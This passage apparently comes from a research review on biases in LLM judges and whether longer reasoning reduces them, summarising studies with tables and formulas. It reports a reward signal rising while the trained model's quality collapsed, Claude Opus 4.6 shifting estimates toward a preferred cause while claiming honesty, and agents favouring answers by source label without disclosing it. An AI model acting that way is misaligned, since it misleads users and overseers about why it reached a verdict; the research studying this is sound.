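| Position | 92.3% / 41.0% | 51.3 | 87.8% / 63.0% | 24.8 |

After training, the model was more accurate against every misleading cue. The gap for majority claims didn't shrink, even though this was the only cue in training and the bias being penalised. It rose slightly, but with so few questions, the rise is probably noise. The gap for distraction fell sharply, and the gap for position halved but was still the largest. The paper's headline result is that accuracy against misleading cues rose from 70.1% to 83.3%. That increase alone doesn't show whether the model became less biased or knew more of the answers.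 The model was also answering questions rather than judging other models' answers.

A reward that checks only the verdict can also miss faults that matter when the judge trains another model. *R-Align* (2026) compared Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, a reward model trained to reason. Their scores on three benchmarks differed by less than a point, but when each was used to train a language model, the quality of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed while its reward kept rising. *R-Align* therefore checks the judge's reasons as well as its verdict. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) also supervises the evaluation process, and *RightDiff* (2026) trains reward models to base their verdicts on the right differences between answers.

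J1's evaluation measures accuracy and the effect of answer order. None of its five benchmarks tests the effect of adding a claimed majority or a false citation, and an average score on RM-Bench can't show whether the consistency reward made the judge rely more on length. J1's existing verdicts could help answer the question about length if someone counted how often the judge chose the longer answer among the pairs it got wrong in both orders, with and without the consistency reward.

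## Whether longer deliberation reduces bias further

Developers can control how much a reasoning model writes before it answers by setting either a thinking budget, which caps the number of reasoning tokens, or an effort level such as low, medium or high. More reasoning costs more and takes longer, so an evaluator needs to know whether the extra reasoning makes a judge less likely to follow a surface cue.

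A longer chain of thought gives a judge more chances to find evidence against a surface cue, but also more room to justify a verdict it reached early because of that cue. Bias should fall as the reasoning budget grows if the judge mostly uses the extra reasoning to find such evidence. If it mostly justifies early verdicts, the justifications should get longer while bias stays about the same.

### Thirty business decisions at four budgets

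Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with 30 short descriptions of managerial decisions. Each description has a plain version and a version with a manipulation known to sway people. There are five descriptions for each of six biases: anchoring (an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it), framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing plan), availability (relying on whatever comes to mind easily) and confirmation bias. The model answers by picking one of 7 or 11 options on a scale, and the bias score is

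s = k × (average option with the manipulation − average option without it) / (number of options − 1)

Here k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's do. If a high anchor raises the average answer on an 11-option scale from 4.0 to 5.6, s is 0.16.

Kraishan made 12,350 calls to seven models from four families, requesting budgets of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens for the reasoning models. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens those models actually used per call.

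| Budget requested | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Only Claude Haiku 4.5 kept to the budgets and reasoned more as they increased, though it used far fewer tokens than the larger ones allowed. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every positive budget, because the service that passed on the requests converted each budget into an effort level. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the smallest positive budget and reasoned even at a budget of zero. Kraishan therefore compared these two with related non-reasoning models, and analysed the number of tokens used instead of the number requested.

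In all four families, the reasoning model was slightly more biased than its comparison model, regardless of the direction of the bias. The average difference of 0.031 was not statistically significant (p = .157, 95% interval −0.010 to +0.074). Given the interval's lower end, reasoning is unlikely to reduce bias by more than 0.010, which is about 4% of the average bias of the comparison models in three of the families (0.24 to 0.29).

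Bias did not reliably fall in any model as the model used more tokens. Claude's bias changed by +0.003 per doubling of tokens, which is indistinguishable from zero. GPT-5.1's bias rose slightly, but it had only one reasoning level above zero, so this result only compares reasoning on with reasoning off.

The scoring may also hide some benefits of reasoning. Kraishan counts any difference in response between the two versions of a description as bias, on the grounds that both contain the same relevant information. On loss aversion, however, the models moved in the opposite direction to people, with an average score of −0.586, the largest of the six. Kraishan suggests that someone who maximised expected value would move the same way. That person would change their answer only if the option with the higher expected value had changed, so part of the measured bias may be correct reasoning, and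 a model that reasoned better could get a worse score.

None of the descriptions involves judging answers. Anchoring is probably the most relevant bias, since a judge's prompt may contain an earlier reviewer's score. It was the only bias that clearly went in the same direction as in humans, with an average of +0.163, and it did not weaken with more reasoning. Kraishan added one line telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This lowered anchoring on all five descriptions, by an average of 0.015, or about a tenth of the effect (p = .057). With five descriptions, a simple sign test can't reach the usual .05 threshold even if all five agree, because the chance of that is 2 × (1/2)^5 = .0625. The instruction may well help, but the measured benefit is small, and anchoring increased in DeepSeek-V3.

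### Effort levels in grading tasks

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested much longer reasoning in LLM judges grading Olympiad proofs. The judges received a problem, a reference solution and a candidate proof, and Grayzel measured how often they agreed with human experts on whether the proof should pass.

On 200 proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement was 0.840 both at its default setting, which used about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof, and at high effort, which used about 10,400. Ten decisions changed, but this did not change overall agreement. The cost rose from $7.07 to $28.61.

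GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gained far more. On a separate sample of 200 proofs, its agreement rose from 0.72 at minimal effort to 0.84 at the highest setting. The minimal-effort score was little better than the roughly 0.685 that the published totals imply a judge would have scored by failing every proof. One explanation for the difference between the models is that a judge needs enough reasoning to work through the proof but gains little from more, and Gemini may already have had enough at its default setting.

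These figures measure accuracy, not bias. Grayzel didn't add surface cues to the proofs, so Gemini could have become more or less susceptible to such cues without any change in its score. To test this, an evaluator could add a false citation to some failed proofs and some passed ones, then have Gemini grade them all at both settings.

Additional computation can also go into repeated runs. Grayzel ran GPT-OSS-120B three more times on each proof. A majority vote over these runs agreed with the experts 84.7% of the time, about the same as a single run (85.1% on average), as we would expect when a judge's errors are correlated across runs. Passing only the proofs that all three runs passed raised agreement to 88.8%. This stricter rule helped because the judge tended to pass too many proofs, but it would make an overly harsh judge even harsher.

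*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* measured position bias directly at different effort levels. Judges scored a text from 1 to 5 using a rubric, and the researchers reordered the list of scores so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 26.4% of the time on a set of short stories.

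The researchers measured the departure from an even split with a chi-squared statistic, which was 151 at low effort, 43 at medium and 58 at high. Anything above 9.49 is statistically significant, so the bias remained at every level. On a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (always the same place), these values are about 0.08, 0.04 and 0.05. Moving from low to medium effort roughly halved the preference. High effort didn't reduce it further, and the small increase there could be chance.

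The same study compared changes to the prompt across six judges. Asking for a step-by-step check weakened the position preference by 8%, and telling the judge to ignore the order weakened it by 1%. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, weakened it by 34%. The examples may help because they give the judge a standard to compare the text with, whereas an instruction to check carefully adds no information.

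Repeating the same prompt was also a poor use of computation. Averaging scores over ten different orders of the rubric improved agreement with human ratings. Averaging over three different orders achieved 70% of that improvement, while averaging ten runs in the same order achieved only 8%.

### Why reasoning length can mislead

If a model has no effort setting, an evaluator might compare its longer chains of thought with its shorter ones. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. Models were asked to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt added that the user had a bet with a friend, and that they would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Other prompts swapped the two causes.

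The threshold was the model's own median estimate when the prompt didn't mention a bet, so an unbiased model should land on the good side half the time:

bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5)

GPT-5.6 had a bias of 0.16, while Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had a bias of about 0.8. This bias comes from preferring an outcome rather than from mistaking a cue for a sign of quality, so it isn't a rule-based mistake in Reason's sense. But the experiment is useful here because it separates the effect of reasoning length from the effect of the effort setting.

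In most of the models, longer reasoning was associated with less bias, partly because models reasoned longer when their first estimate was on the bad side. Claude Opus 4.8 finished on the good side 92% of the time when it began there and 48% of the time when it began on the bad side.

Suppose half of the runs begin on the good side and half on the bad side, and those that begin on the bad side are all longer. The short runs, 92% of which end on the good side, then have a bias of 2 × (0.92 − 0.5) = 0.84, and the long runs have a bias of −0.04, so longer reasoning appears to remove the bias. But the first estimates were evenly split, and 70% of the final ones are on the good side, a bias of 0.40. This bias arose during the reasoning, because runs left the bad side much more often than the good side (48% against 8%).

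In every model Betley and colleagues tested, the final answers were more biased than the first estimates. In one run, the good cause would win only if Claude Opus 4.6 gave an estimate below 40 million. The model lowered its estimate from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly writing that it was giving an honest estimate.

Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 were nevertheless all less biased at maximum effort than at high effort. The user sets the effort level before the model makes its first estimate, so the selection effect can't explain this result. Reasoning can therefore push an answer in the preferred direction within a run, even though a higher effort setting makes the final answers less biased on average.

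In another test, models had to choose at random between two leisure activities. At lower effort levels, where they often wrote no reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 tended to choose the activities they had rated more highly. They showed no such preference at maximum effort. GPT-5.5 remained strongly biased at its extra-high setting, with a correlation of 0.82 between its ratings and its choices. Giving it a tool that flipped a coin reduced the correlation to 0.14. With a clock instead, the correlation was still 0.53, because GPT-5.5 often checked the time before deciding which times would count for which activity.

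The selection problem can also make reasoning look harmful. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that when irrelevant material was added to questions, longer answers were less accurate for every model and benchmark tested. It sorted five answers to each question by length, so the models may have written more because they were already confused.

### Returning to a familiar problem

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, avoided part of this problem by also requesting different amounts of reasoning. They looked for tasks on which more reasoning made models less accurate. In one task, they told the model that the user had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as it reasoned for longer.

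The results show that a model can get an easy question wrong by reasoning about it for longer, but not how common the problem is. The researchers built these tasks to expose failures, and they found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests.

Some of the questions resembled famous puzzles. One gave a 50.7% chance that two people in a room of n shared a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The answer is one, but models often wrote that the question looked like the birthday paradox and applied the complicated solution. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added more distracting statements, apparently because these made the paradox harder to recognise. This is close to Reason's strong-but-wrong rule, since the familiar solution caused more errors when the resemblance was clearer.

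In another task, models predicted students' grades from details of their lives. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on hours of study, which had a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which were less predictive. Showing it examples of other students and their grades largely corrected this. A judge might make a similar error if it first focuses on whether an answer is correct, then finds reasons to weigh its tone or layout. If so, graded examples might help more than a larger reasoning budget, as the reference points did for rubric order.

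In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered well-known puzzles so that the usual solution no longer applied, then tested whether models detected the change. In the altered Fibonacci puzzle, the rabbits were "permanently infertile", so their number could never grow. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and gave the usual growing sequence.

Qwen3-32B solved 67.7% of the altered puzzles with reasoning off and 37.2% with it on, even though it understood the changes more often when reasoning. A separate model checked the start of each response and found that Qwen3 had understood the altered conditions in 96% of attempts with reasoning and 84% without. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score also fell with reasoning, from 73.3% to 52.8%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 66% either way.

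Jang and colleagues then limited Qwen3-32B's reasoning on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. When the model reached the limit, they made it answer immediately. The table shows the share of problems it solved.

| Reasoning limit | Altered problems | Original problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 51.5% | 28.7% |
| 6,000 tokens | 39.7% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 tokens | 36.0% | 57.4% |
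| No added limit | 29.6% | 72.8% |

A tight limit raised accuracy by 21.9 points on the altered problems but lowered it by 44.1 points on the originals. It would therefore improve overall accuracy only if more than about two-thirds of the problems were altered (44.1 / (44.1 + 21.9) = 67%). The exact threshold is uncertain because there were only 34 altered AIME problems, but few evaluators would face a set with such a high proportion of altered problems.

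For a judge, the nearest equivalent may be a rubric that reverses the usual scale, so that 1 means excellent. The judge might interpret the rubric correctly and still treat the reversal as a mistake. Running the same judge on normal and reversed rubrics at several effort levels would show whether more reasoning makes this more likely.

### Debate between judges

Evaluators can also add deliberation by having several models discuss a verdict. In *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a judge scored two answers, a critic responded, and the judge reconsidered its scores. The exchange continued for three rounds. The researchers measured how often the final verdict stayed the same after they changed the prompt in one of four ways. This table shows the MT-Bench results before the debate and after one round, with each judge debating a copy of itself.

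| Judge | Answers swapped | One answer lengthened | Majority claim added | Told to reason first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 77.2% → 69.6% | 73.6% → 65.4% | 72.8% → 68.7% | 79.5% → 72.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.3% → 66.7% | 71.6% → 63.7% | 74.6% → 66.7% | 83.5% → 73.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4% → 77.3% | 72.0% → 66.5% | 78.3% → 75.6% | 82.1% → 69.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.1% → 71.5% | 74.6% → 68.7% | 74.8% → 72.1% | 88.3% → 75.8% |

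Consistency fell in every case, and two further rounds mostly failed to restore it. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. The last column suggests that debate may simply have made the verdicts less stable under any change. An instruction to reason first doesn't favour either answer, yet it produced the largest average fall, at 10.8 points, compared with 8.7 for order, 6.9 for length and 4.4 for majority claims. Such instability would be unsurprising, because the prompt encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge. Running the same debate twice with an unchanged prompt would show how much of the fall was noise.

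A critic without position bias worked better. Ma and colleagues used a critic modified with PINE, which makes a model's output independent of the answers' order. After three rounds of debate, GPT-4o-mini's position consistency rose to 83.1%, from 79.3% without debate, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose only from 81.4% to 82.1%. The critic may have helped because, unlike a copy of the judge, it gave an opinion that the answers' order couldn't influence.

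They also tested a meta-judge, which reads several judges' verdicts and gives its own. Its consistency was usually within about two points of a single judge's. With four judges, GPT-4o-mini's position consistency rose from 79.3% to 85.4% on a second set of answers, but its resistance to added length fell slightly. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Verdicts that don't mention the cue

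If longer reasoning helped a judge identify and discount a cue, the judge's explanation should sometimes mention that cue. Betley and colleagues tested this by giving coding agents a file of questions, each with four answers, and asking them to pick the best answer to each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to four other models, so an unbiased judge would pick each label 25% of the time.

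Both agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex running GPT-5.4, favoured answers labelled as coming from stronger models. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code picked answers labelled Claude 3 Opus 37% of the time and answers labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time. The researchers examined 250 runs for each agent on each of two datasets, and neither agent ever told the user that the labels had affected or might have biased its choices. The researchers didn't examine the agents' private reasoning, where the agents may have considered the labels.

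*The Silent Judge* (2025) describes a similar problem with dates. On a set of creative writing, GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 16%, and Gemini's by 4%, in favour of answers labelled as written in 2025 over those labelled 1950. As with the source labels in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, an evaluator can measure this effect only by changing the label and running the judge again.

When a judge's reasoning doesn't mention a cue that influenced its verdict, the reasoning may be rationalisation, constructed after the judge had already reached the verdict. The cue may instead have affected how the judge weighed each point, with the reasoning still contributing to the verdict. Judges do sometimes mention the cue. R1, for example, openly deferred to a 90% majority.

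One way to test whether a model's reasoning affects its answer is to remove steps from the reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) calls a step decorative if removing it doesn't change the answer. In one example, Claude Opus used two steps to correctly answer a question about a cancer patient who developed ringing in the ears after chemotherapy, and removing either step left the answer unchanged. This doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect, because the remaining step or the question itself may have been enough to reach the answer.

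A better test for judges would stop the reasoning at several points and ask for a verdict each time, with and without the cue. If the cue determined the first verdict, and that verdict stayed the same while the judge discussed the answers' merits, that would be good evidence of rationalisation. If the judge initially chose the favoured answer but changed its verdict when it found an error, the reasoning would have turned up evidence against that answer. Betley and colleagues' record of successive giraffe estimates is a version of this test for numbers.

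The cue may matter more than the judge's reasoning. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, the prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in whether LLM judges changed their verdicts. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, even though only some of the judges reasoned first.

Keeping the cue away from the judge can therefore be more effective than asking it to think more. Betley and colleagues told their agents to load only the columns appropriate for a fair assessment, which removed Claude Code's bias but not Codex's. When they told the agents to load only the questions and answers, leaving out the labels, neither agent showed any bias.
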